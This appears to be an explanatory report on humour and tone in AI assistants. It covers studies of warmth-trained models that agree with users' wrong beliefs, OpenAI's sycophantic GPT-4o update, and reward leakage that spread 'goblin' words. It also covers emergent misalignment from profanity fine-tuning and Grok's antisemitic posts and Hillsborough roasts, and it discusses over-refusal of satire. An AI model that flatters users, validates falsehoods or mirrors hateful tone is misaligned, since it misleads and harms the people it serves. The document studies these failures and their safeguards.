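| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
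| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the study's illustration, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model's reply states that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model's reply expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

The study's summary reports increases of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages, so that range can only apply to some models and conditions. Even 7.4 points is a large increase for a change meant to affect only style.

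Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the training data contains. To test whether this explained the warm models' errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. Reply length also explains little of the warm models' increase in errors. Their replies were shorter, but the increase was still 7.0 points after the researchers adjusted for length.

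The warm models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only the standard tests would probably have concluded that the new tone was safe.

Instructing a model to be warm had a similar effect to training it to be warm, but the effect was smaller and less consistent. When users stated a wrong belief, the warm system prompt raised errors by up to 14 points in Qwen and 12 in Llama. Developers who use a preset instead of retraining still need to check accuracy.

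The rewritten training data is the weakest part of the experiment. The researchers compared only 50 of the 3,667 rewritten replies with the originals. If 3% of the rewrites had introduced an error, there would be more than a one-in-five chance that a sample of 50 included none of them. Their definition of warmth includes validating language and informal register as well as empathy, so some of the extra agreement may come from learning to validate people. The study also can't show whether an informal register alone would cause errors.

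Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They haven't tested either approach. The second resembles multi-objective training with minimum standards, one of which would be accuracy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year before the warmth study appeared in *Nature*, OpenAI had a similar problem in a released product. On 25 April 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

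OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

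An example with invented numbers shows how a small change in weights can do this. Suppose an honest reply beats a flattering one by 1 point on the main signal, but the flattering reply wins by 2 points on user feedback. The honest reply is ahead by 0.1 when feedback has 30% of the weight, but behind by 0.2 at 40%. If the two replies start out equally likely and β is 0.1, raising the weight from 30% to 40% cuts the share of honest replies from 73% to 12%. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

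OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because the users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

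On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about a reply when they read it, and people may well enjoy flattery that they would later regret acting on.

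OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality and behaviour as reasons to block a release. It also planned to let people choose among several default personalities, because no single one could suit 500 million weekly users. However, it found cases in which one form of personalisation, the model's memory of a user, made sycophancy worse. It had no evidence that this happened broadly.

### How goblins spread

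ChatGPT's menu of personalities later caused it to use the words "goblin" and "gremlin" more often. Users had complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. When OpenAI checked for verbal habits, it found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to the Nerdy preset. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies did.

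The instructions that OpenAI quotes ask for playfulness and don't mention creatures. The reward that OpenAI used to train the personality seems to have caused the model to mention them. In 76.2% of the datasets that researchers examined, the reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same task without either word.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But during training, creature words also became more common without the instructions, and by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks that training on the model's own output then strengthened the habit, because some rewarded answers containing goblins became examples for SFT and taught the next model to mention goblins routinely. That model's training data also contained many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most uses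 of "frog" were legitimate.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired Nerdy, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. That model never had a Nerdy preset but used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction against them to its coding tool, Codex.

The account is OpenAI's investigation of itself, and the company doesn't report training a model without the reward to confirm the cause. But the evidence fits together well, and GPT-5.5 is a good test of the explanation because it inherited the habit without the preset. The result is discouraging for anyone who wants to personalise tone, because a style that OpenAI rewarded for a small minority of replies also appeared in replies to people who had never asked for it.

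OpenAI admits that one "little goblin" in an answer can be charming. Like the scarecrow joke, it becomes tiresome when repeated, and a score for a single reply doesn't measure that repetition.

### When a manner brings a character with it

Goblins did little harm, but a more serious problem might arise if a model trained to use a rude or mocking style also adopts the attitudes of people who write that way. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated ones. In the best-known case, GPT-4o gave malicious replies to ordinary questions after training on insecure code.

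Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found patterns in the model's activations that correspond to misaligned personas, including a toxic one that had the strongest influence on emergent misalignment. On this explanation, training on the narrow task also strengthens a character who would do such a thing. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment.

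*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports an informal experiment that used swearing instead of bad code as training data. The blogger megasilverfist collected factual answers about Wikipedia topics and had a model rewrite them with frequent swear words. Two models filtered out rewrites that had changed more than the language, which left about 2,000. The blogger then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these and asked it unrelated questions.

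An AI judge rated many of the model's replies as badly misaligned. The blogger read the 75 with the worst ratings and considered only ten clearly malicious and another two merely selfish. Most of the 75 were what one might expect from somebody who swears a lot. When a user said they were bored, for example, the model insulted them and demanded to know what was boring them. A version of the model trained on the answers without swearing gave no malicious replies.

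This evidence is weak because it comes from one small model and mostly from one person's readings. The model that rewrote the answers may also have added hostility that the filters missed. A short follow-up, megasilverfist's *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, reports that the swearing model's activations had shifted in a different direction from those of other misaligned models. This suggests that it had picked up a different character rather than a milder version of the malicious one.

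Sarcasm may be closer to what a developer of a witty assistant would want. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that training on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. This finding is about the effects of misaligned data, so it doesn't show that training a model to be sarcastic makes it deceptive, and many honest people are sarcastic.

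They also found that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from the same content did. If this holds for comedy, training an assistant on nasty stand-up routines might do less harm than training it on the same jokes rewritten as its replies to users.

Training a model on good examples can make it behave badly in other contexts. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on behaviour that was right in one context and tested them in another where it was wrong. The share of misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1% on questions of gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2% on questions of privacy. The study didn't cover jokes, but they seem especially vulnerable to this problem. A model trained only on good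 jokes told at the right moment could still learn to tell such jokes at the wrong moment.

### Matching a register without agreeing

A casual user who gets a casual reply may feel that the assistant is on their side, but matching someone's register doesn't require agreeing with them. If someone writes "antibiotics will sort my cold out right lol", the assistant can answer "sadly not, colds are viruses so antibiotics won't touch them", which contradicts the user's belief in the user's own register. A formal reply can just as easily be sycophantic, for instance by praising the user's sound clinical reasoning. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise lets context change the tone of an answer but not its truthfulness.

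People who write to each other casually are often friends, and friends tend to soften bad news. If a model's training data doesn't separate casual writing from softened bad news, the model may not learn to separate them. A tester can check for this by asking the same question in different registers and with different opinions attached. The error rates below are invented.

| User's register | No opinion | Correct opinion | Wrong opinion |
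|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 10% | 6% | 18% |
| Casual | 10% | 6% | 30% |

Casual language does no harm here when the user has no opinion. A wrong opinion adds 8 points to the error rate for formal users and 20 for casual ones, so the model gives in more easily to casual users. The middle column is there to catch a model that contradicts everyone, which would do well on wrong opinions and badly on correct ones. Testers should also have people rate how well each reply matches the user's register, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by answering everyone formally.

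The judge needs a similar check that varies a reply's tone but keeps its content fixed. In the profanity experiment, the model answered a bored user with an enthusiastic, foul-mouthed description of the seed vault on Svalbard, and the AI judge gave the reply 10 out of 100 for alignment. The blogger then told the judge to ignore profanity, which reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Scoring the same description with and without the swear words would show how many points the judge deducts for language alone.

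Researchers could test humour in the same way without training new models, because Maiya and colleagues released humorous versions of all three of their models. They could give these versions the questions from the warmth study and compare their errors with those of the original models and another persona, such as the mathematical one. Some of the questions should come from users who are grieving, because the humorous persona is meant to bring levity even to serious topics, according to its constitution.

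## Jokes that demean, misfire or are taken seriously

A joke told to a grieving user fails because of its timing. Other jokes fail because they demean somebody or because a reader believes them. An assistant can also fail by refusing to write satire that an ordinary newspaper would print.

These four failures need different remedies. A filter that looks for insults would catch a racist joke but miss the pun about Tom's last words. Labelling a reply as a joke might stop people from believing it, but wouldn't make an insult hurt less. Refusing every risky request would prevent demeaning, ill-timed and misleading jokes, but would also block most satire.

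### Humour scores and harmful punchlines

A developer who trains a model to earn high humour scores needs to know whether nastier jokes score higher. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six openly available models: OLMo 2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 32 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B.

The researchers started with about 540,000 jokes from Reddit and used a classifier to find the ones that relied on social stereotypes. They removed the punchlines, discarded any setup that the classifier still flagged, and sampled 10,000 of the remaining innocuous setups. Each model wrote five punchlines per setup, with instructions to make the whole joke funny. The models then repeated the task in the style of 50 famous comedians, for a total of about 15 million jokes. In one example, OLMo 7B completed a harmless setup with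 a pun on "bar" that relied on the stereotype of the drunken Irishman.

The researchers scored the jokes with a humour model they trained to predict Reddit upvotes and with existing classifiers for stereotypes and toxicity. They also had a general language model sort each joke into one of three levels for each quality, such as "not funny", "amusing" and "hilarious" for humour. The harm levels in the table come from the general model, and the upvote model's averages cover only the best of the five punchlines for each setup.

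| Level of harm | Average from the upvote model | Labelled "hilarious" |
|---|---|---|
| No stereotype | 0.834 | 68.7% |
| Subtle stereotype | 0.869 | 67.9% |
| Strong stereotype | 0.891 | 80.9% |
| Not toxic | 0.844 | 62.1% |
| Mildly toxic | 0.863 | 90.5% |
| Severely toxic | 0.900 | 83.0% |

Dogra and colleagues describe a loop in which models write harmful jokes and automatic judges reward them, but the effect in their data is small. The humour model predicts the logarithm of a joke's upvotes plus one, so the rise in its score from 0.834 to 0.891 amounts to at most about one extra upvote for a typical joke. The correlation between the general model's labels for humour and stereotypes was only about 0.10, and the correlation between humour and toxicity was 0.21.

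Even a weak correlation between humour and toxicity matters when a developer keeps only the funniest jokes. Suppose both traits follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.21, and 35% of candidate jokes are toxic. If the developer keeps the funniest of every 50 candidates, about 53% of the jokes kept will be toxic.

The researchers suggest that stereotypes cause the higher scores, because each model wrote several punchlines for the same setup. But their averages keep only one punchline per setup, so the stereotyped and unstereotyped jokes have different setups. For OLMo 13B, jokes with gender stereotypes averaged 0.780, while jokes with racial stereotypes averaged 0.612, lower than jokes that mentioned no group at all (0.669). Jokes that mentioned a group without stereotyping it averaged 0.746, almost the same as jokes with religious stereotypes. Some of the effect may therefore come from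 mentioning a group rather than stereotyping it.

Dogra and colleagues also measured surprisal, the average of −log(probability) over the tokens of a punchline, which is lower for text that is more predictable to the model. In the three OLMo models, strongly stereotyped punchlines were more predictable than unstereotyped ones, with a surprisal of 2.76 compared with 2.83. In the other three models they were less predictable, with a surprisal of 2.75 compared with 2.65.

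Imitating comedians raised the share of jokes that the classifiers flagged as stereotyped from 54.9% to 59.1%, and the share flagged as toxic from 70.9% to 75.8%. With the general model, the toxic share rose by a similar amount, from 34.6% to 39.3%, but the stereotyped share hardly rose. Some of the increase presumably comes from accurate imitation, since one of the 50 comedians, Don Rickles, was known for insulting his audience.

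Telling two of the models to complete the joke "without being offensive" reduced stereotypes more than toxicity. The stereotyped share fell from 61% to 52% for OLMo 13B and from 61% to 44% for the smaller Mistral model, but the toxic share fell by one or two percentage points for each. These rates are probably higher than an ordinary request for a joke would produce, because every setup came from a joke with a stereotyped punchline. A model whose training data included the original Reddit joke might have reproduced the punchline from memory.

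### What people found funny

The evidence so far depends on automatic judges, so Dogra and colleagues also used human ratings from *Getting Serious about Humor*, in which models had turned serious headlines into satire. Depending on the model, 20% to 24% of the satirical headlines that people found funny contained stereotypes, compared with 9% to 16% of those they found unfunny.

This sample is too small to establish that people find stereotyped satire funnier, though they may well do so. The smallest counts that fit the published percentages are 25 stereotyped headlines out of 117 funny ones, and 21 out of 158 unfunny ones. If stereotypes made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 13.

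The toxicity ratings have a more basic problem, which is that the language model used for this test labelled about 82% of the original, serious headlines as toxic. News is often about crime, war and death, and the model seems to have labelled headlines as toxic because their subjects were unpleasant, not because they showed an unpleasant attitude towards those subjects. In the main experiment, the toxicity classifier flagged about twice as many jokes as the general model did, so at least one of them must be a poor measure of what people would call toxic.

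Image generators can also change whom they depict when someone asks for humour. Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni (2025) had ChatGPT make pictures funnier and examined 600 images from 150 prompts. PsyPost's *Scientists just found a novel way to uncover AI biases* reports that stereotypical portrayals of age, body weight and visual impairment became more prominent in the funnier versions, while racial and gender minorities appeared less often.

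One explanation is that OpenAI had guarded more carefully against jokes about race and gender than against jokes about weight and age. The study can't confirm this because it didn't compare versions of the system with and without those safeguards. The people who disappeared from the funnier pictures were not mocked in them, but a system that leaves minorities out of every comic scene is also biased.

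### Why a group's reaction changes the joke

Disparagement humour belittles a person or a social group. The psychologists Thomas Ford and Mark Ferguson argued in 2004 that it does much of its harm by changing what people think is acceptable. On their account, if nobody objects to a sexist joke, listeners may infer that the group doesn't take sexism seriously. Those who already hold sexist views may then feel freer to act on them, even if the joke hasn't changed anyone's views.

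Argüello Gutiérrez, Carretero-Dios and colleagues (2018), in *It's funny if the group says so*, tested the influence of group norms on 195 people. Participants saw either neutral humour or humour that disparaged their own group, and learned that the group either approved or disapproved of such humour. They found the humour funnier when the group approved. Participants reacted differently to neutral and disparaging humour when the group disapproved, but their reactions did not differ significantly when it approved. With about 49 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

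Group approval also made people who had seen the disparaging humour more likely to accept its stereotypes as realistic and representative of their own group. Benign-violation theory explains the extra amusement, since a norm that permits a joke can make the violation in it seem harmless. People may then also have less reason to question the stereotype behind the joke.

When Reddit users upvote a joke about a minority, their votes reflect what their community permits as well as how funny the joke is, which complicates using the votes as training data. Later readers who see the votes have a reason to find the joke more acceptable. A model trained on the votes may tell the joke to people outside any such community.

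### Testing "punching up" as a rule

Comedians often say that a joke should punch up, at people with more power than the teller, and not down at people with less. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, found that several models already behave roughly this way. They wrote 80 requests for jokes, some with benign aims and some malicious, and filled in the speaker and target from 33 identities. They then swapped the two and compared refusal rates:

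refusal gap = |refusal rate when A jokes about B − refusal rate when B jokes about A|

The table gives the gap in percentage points for five pairs, each with one of the largest gaps in its category. In every pair with a gap, models refused less often when the first identity joked about the second.

| Pair | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
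| Poor, wealthy | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Physically disabled, able-bodied | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| Black, White | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Fat, skinny | 27.5 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| Janitor, software engineer | 33.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 2.5 |

In one case, a model was asked to write a joke for a satirical Twitter thread, attacking the target for being stupid. When the speaker was Asian and the target was White, it wrote that the White guy stared at a can of orange juice for hours because the label said "concentrate". It refused when the speaker was White and the target was Asian. The punchline doesn't depend on the man's race, so the model could have written the joke for anybody by leaving race out.

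Kim and colleagues count these gaps as unfair because they assume that changing only a person's identity shouldn't change a model's answer. People who think jokes should "punch up" at the more powerful would reject that principle for jokes. They would say that a wealthy man mocking the poor isn't doing the same thing as a poor man mocking the rich, so refusing only the wealthy man's request might be reasonable. The refusal gaps alone don't show which view is right.

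The results of another of their experiments are harder to defend on those grounds. They took 400 jokes that didn't mention anyone's identity and asked the models whether the teller's intention was benign, uncertain or malicious, scored as −1, 0 and 1. Claude's average score was 0.77 higher when an able-bodied person told the jokes to a disabled person than when the roles were reversed. 0.77 is the gap that would result if Claude switched from benign to malicious on about 38 of every 100 identical jokes. The average difference across all pairs of identities was smaller, between 0.07 and 0.20 depending on the model. Newer models have replaced most of the five models tested, so current gaps may differ.

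Punching up has further weaknesses as a rule for a model. It depends on the speaker's social position, but the assistant has none and the user can invent one. When Kim and colleagues specified that the speaker was a janitor, refusals fell by about 15 percentage points compared with requests that named no speaker, so a user who wants a cruel joke has a reason to claim to be a janitor. The rule can also give conflicting answers because there is more than one kind of power. If a poor Christian tenant wants a joke about a rich Muslim landlord, the rule allows it on grounds of wealth but not religion. Antisemites commonly portray Jews as secretly powerful, so someone who believes this will think an antisemitic joke punches up.

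A more workable rule would depend on what the joke mocks its target for. It would allow jokes about a banker's hidden fees and reject jokes about the banker's religion, no matter who asked for them. This would protect satire of powerful people without ranking every identity by privilege. It would still wrongly reject some affectionate jokes about group membership, such as those the bride wanted about her own Greek family, unless the model could also consider their audience.

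### How sure a model should be before it jokes

A joke that demeans nobody can still arrive at a terrible moment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fitting joke is worth 1 point more than a plain reply and a misplaced one costs 20. If p is the probability that the joke fits, its expected value is

p − 20 × (1 − p)

This is positive only when p is greater than 20/21, or about 95%. More generally, if a fitting joke gains g and a misplaced one loses c, joking has a positive expected value when p is greater than c / (g + c). The table uses g = 1 throughout.

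| Cost of a misplaced joke | Probability of fit needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 100 | 99% |

The formula's threshold mainly discourages unrequested jokes in conversations where something painful might be going on. A model following it would still joke when someone asks for a witty podcast name, because a joke almost certainly fits there and a bad one does little harm.

A model also has to estimate p well. If it jokes whenever it is 97% sure but is right only 90% of the time, each joke loses 1.1 points on average. Someone telling jokes at dinner can see a guest's face fall and change the subject. A model that can't see the user may get no sign of the mistake, because an offended user can close the window without replying.

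An airline might add the same cheerful joke to every message confirming a changed flight. If 2% of the passengers are travelling to a funeral and everyone else enjoys the joke, it fits 98% of the time and passes the 95% test. Sending it to a million people doesn't by itself change that result, because the gains and losses grow in proportion.

However, repetition can change the size of each gain and loss. Regular passengers who have seen the joke before may enjoy it only half as much. Several members of one bereaved family may receive it, and a newspaper may collect their complaints, so each mistake could count as a loss of 40 instead of 20. The threshold then rises to 40/40.5, or about 98.8%, and the airline should drop the joke.

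Automation also repeats errors of judgement. If the true share of funeral travellers is 6%, the original gain of 0.58 points per message becomes a loss of 0.26. An employee who misjudged the situation might upset a few passengers before a colleague said something, but the automated message could reach all one million. Developers should therefore set a higher threshold for automated text than the simple calculation gives, especially when nobody is watching for complaints.

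### When Google served jokes as advice

In May 2024, Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, placing summaries written by a language model above its ordinary search results. In response to a search about cheese sliding off pizza, one overview suggested adding non-toxic glue to the sauce, an idea people traced to a joke in an old Reddit comment. Another recommended eating at least one small rock a day, which came from a satirical article in *The Onion*.

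The search system found pages that matched the question, and the language model turned their contents into advice. Nobody had asked for a joke, and the model wasn't generating one. A Reddit reader could have recognised the glue comment as a joke from its tone and surroundings, but the summary removed both. In Raskin's terms, the system converted text from the joking mode into sincere communication.

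Liz Reid, then head of Google Search, said that hardly anyone had seriously asked how many rocks to eat before screenshots of the answer spread, so little serious material existed on the subject. A geology software company had republished the *Onion* article on its website, which helped make it look relevant. Google responded by limiting satire and humour in these summaries, improving its detection of nonsensical questions, and relying less on user-written posts where they could give misleading advice.

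These changes would help even if the model never learned to get a joke, because they restrict what it reads. But forums contain a lot of good practical advice from funny people, and the model would miss some of it. Models' grasp of humour was still unreliable the following year, according to Cardiff University's *Why the long interface?*, an article about the study *Pun Unintended*. Jose Camacho-Collados, one of the researchers, advised people to take models' outputs "with a pinch of salt". His team wants models to recognise when they don't understand something. A search assistant that can't tell whether a post is serious could then leave it out or tell the user that it may be a joke.

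### Grok and the tone of a thread

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, it praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*. X deleted some of the posts several hours later, and xAI apologised the following Saturday.

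The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation, posted from Grok's account. The company had experimented with removing parts of Grok's instructions and identified three as the cause. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply like a human, keep things engaging and avoid repeating information.

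According to xAI, these instructions sometimes led Grok to set aside its core values to make a reply engaging. They also made it reinforce any leanings a user had already expressed, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. The company particularly blamed the instruction about tone and context, which it said led Grok to prioritize matching earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing.

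Matching a user's tone is fine when they write "yooooooooo" and want a casual greeting. But in a hateful thread, the tone comes from the hatred, so a reply can't match it fully without adopting some of the attitude. OpenAI's Model Spec addresses this by ranking tone below its rules on hateful content. Grok's instructions apparently had no ranking strong enough to do this.

xAI blamed the posts on outdated code in an update that was active for 16 hours, according to the apology quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts*. It described the problem as independent of the underlying language model. The update probably did trigger the posts, but the model still had to be capable of writing them when instructed to be blunt and engaging. Another model might have responded to the same instructions with mild sarcasm.

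Outsiders also noticed a separate change to Grok's public instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had updated them over the 4 July weekend to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. She adds that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed. xAI investigated itself, and Willison's extract includes no test results, so outsiders can't tell how much each change mattered.

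### The football roasts of March 2026

Eight months later, Grok caused another scandal, this time by complying when people on X asked for vulgar posts about religions, football clubs and each other. Social Media Today's *More scrutiny for xAI’s Grok following racist remarks* describes how football fans asked for roasts of rival clubs and got jokes about the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which a crush killed 97 Liverpool supporters. Grok also mocked the 1958 Munich air crash, which killed eight Manchester United players, and the death of the Liverpool forward Diogo Jota in a car crash the previous July.

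Moise (2026), in *Grok, implicat într-o controversă online după apariția unor mesaje rasiste și ofensatoare*, summarises a Sky News investigation. When an account associated with Celtic supporters asked for vulgar comments about Rangers, Grok brought up the 1971 disaster at Rangers' Ibrox stadium. Grok also blamed Liverpool supporters for the Hillsborough disaster. The police had made the same accusation in 1989, and the victims' families spent years getting it overturned.

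The roast repeated a false accusation about Hillsborough, demeaning the dead with a claim that some readers could believe. Social Media Today describes the remarks as offensive but not misinformation, because they referred to real events. Hillsborough was a real event, but the accusation about it was still misinformation. Checking only for offensiveness or only for accuracy would have missed part of the harm.

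The request for a roast didn't make these jokes harmless, because the football fans had asked for jokes about other people, unlike the balding professor in the Model Spec, who asked for jokes about himself. Nor did the passage of 37 years make them harmless. McGraw and colleagues found that distance in time can make a tragedy funnier, but Hillsborough still wasn't remote for families who had spent much of that time clearing the victims' names.

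The British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible", and some of them later disappeared from X. Moise notes that Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, and that a court could block the platform. LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s X, xAI Launch Investigation After Grok Chatbot Generates ‘Racist’ Content* (2026) reports that X and xAI began an investigation. Although Grok had made a false accusation, Musk defended it by posting that only Grok speaks the truth.

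### Offence scores and lost satire

The most obvious safeguard is to score each joke for offence separately from humour, as HaHackathon's raters did. A developer could use the offence scores in multi-objective training or block every joke that scores above a set limit.

In the headline experiment, Dogra and colleagues' rater labelled as toxic between 79% and 87% of the satirical headlines that people found funny, depending on which model wrote them. The smallest counts that fit these percentages are 99 toxic headlines out of 117. On these figures, a developer who used this rater to block toxic text would lose about 85% of the funny headlines. Blocking only stereotyped headlines would remove about 21%.

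Earlier classifiers made a related mistake. In 2024, Kenneth and colleagues trained 14 models to recognise styles of humour, and all of them struggled to identify friendly jokes, often mistaking them for aggressive ones. For example, a model labelled as aggressive a joke that the dataset classed as friendly, which advised people to love a man a little and understand him a lot, and to love a woman a lot and not try to understand her. Using a second model to separate friendly jokes from aggressive ones raised the score for recognising friendly humour by about 12%. Results from Dogra and colleagues in 2026 suggest that the general problem remains, since their two methods of detecting toxicity disagreed on a third or more of the jokes.

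When demeaning jokes are rare, even an accurate filter can block more acceptable jokes than demeaning ones. Suppose 40 of 1,000 satirical jokes are demeaning, and a filter catches 90% of these and wrongly blocks 10% of the others. It blocks 36 demeaning jokes and 96 acceptable ones. A developer can reduce this loss by having the model rewrite blocked jokes instead of refusing, as long as the new version still has a satirical target.

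Offence scores also do little about timing unless the scorer reads the conversation as well as the joke.

### Asking first and choosing an audience

An assistant could instead ask whether the user would like a joke. In the earlier example, a fitting joke gained 1 point and a misplaced one cost 20. Suppose that asking spoils some of the surprise, so a welcome joke gains only 0.8, and that the question itself costs 5 if the user is in no mood for it. Asking then has an expected value of

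0.8 × p − 5 × (1 − p)

On these numbers, the assistant should answer plainly when p is below about 86%, ask before joking when p is between about 86% and 98.7%, and joke without asking only when p is higher. Offering a joke would still hurt the mourner, though less than the pun would.

Asking users first whether they want a joke does little harm to satire when they have come for comedy anyway. It does more harm to dry remarks and deadpan, which rarely work once announced. It also protects only the person who answers. The Celtic supporter would have happily agreed to a joke about Ibrox, but the bereaved families would have had no say.

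Audience settings have the same weakness when replies are public. Social Media Today links the football posts to Grok's "unhinged mode", which lets users ask for vulgar roasts. If only the person who chose that mode could read the replies, every reader would have agreed to the vulgarity, but Grok posted them publicly on X. A setting for private conversations should therefore not automatically apply to public posts.

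In private use, a user setting could preserve a lot of satire by allowing dark or political jokes that a cautious default would refuse. The comedians who complained about filters in the 2023 workshops might have welcomed one. Some satire would still be lost, because many people never change their settings and would see only the mildest jokes. Satire also often aims to unsettle people who disagree with it, and those people are the least likely to choose to see it.

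A setting that sends disparaging jokes to people whose group approves of them recreates the condition in which participants in the group norms experiment accepted the stereotypes most readily. These users would complain less, so the developer might conclude that the setting was working well. The developer could reduce this risk by letting people choose sharper jokes about politics and public conduct while keeping the same limits on jokes about group membership.

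### Human review before publication

A human reviewer can notice facts that are missing from the conversation, such as a disaster in that morning's news. Review suits greeting cards, advertisements and scheduled posts, where a short delay does little harm. It would also have suited the airline's message, since a single review could have stopped the joke from reaching people travelling to funerals.

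Having people review every joke is much less practical for a chatbot that answers thousands of people. If a service writes 1,000 jokes an hour and each review takes two minutes, it needs about 33 people reviewing constantly. Reviewing only the risky jokes would reduce the work, but the service would then have to identify them with an automatic score, which is prone to all the errors described above.

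Delays from review harm topical satire the most, because a joke about this afternoon's speech may be stale by tomorrow. Reviewers also have an incentive to be too strict, because their employer may blame them for approving a cruel joke, but nobody notices when they reject a good one. They may therefore demand the same 95% certainty for a joke about a minister's speech as for one sent to a grieving stranger. A publisher can check for this by having a second person review a sample of the rejected jokes and counting each good one as an error.
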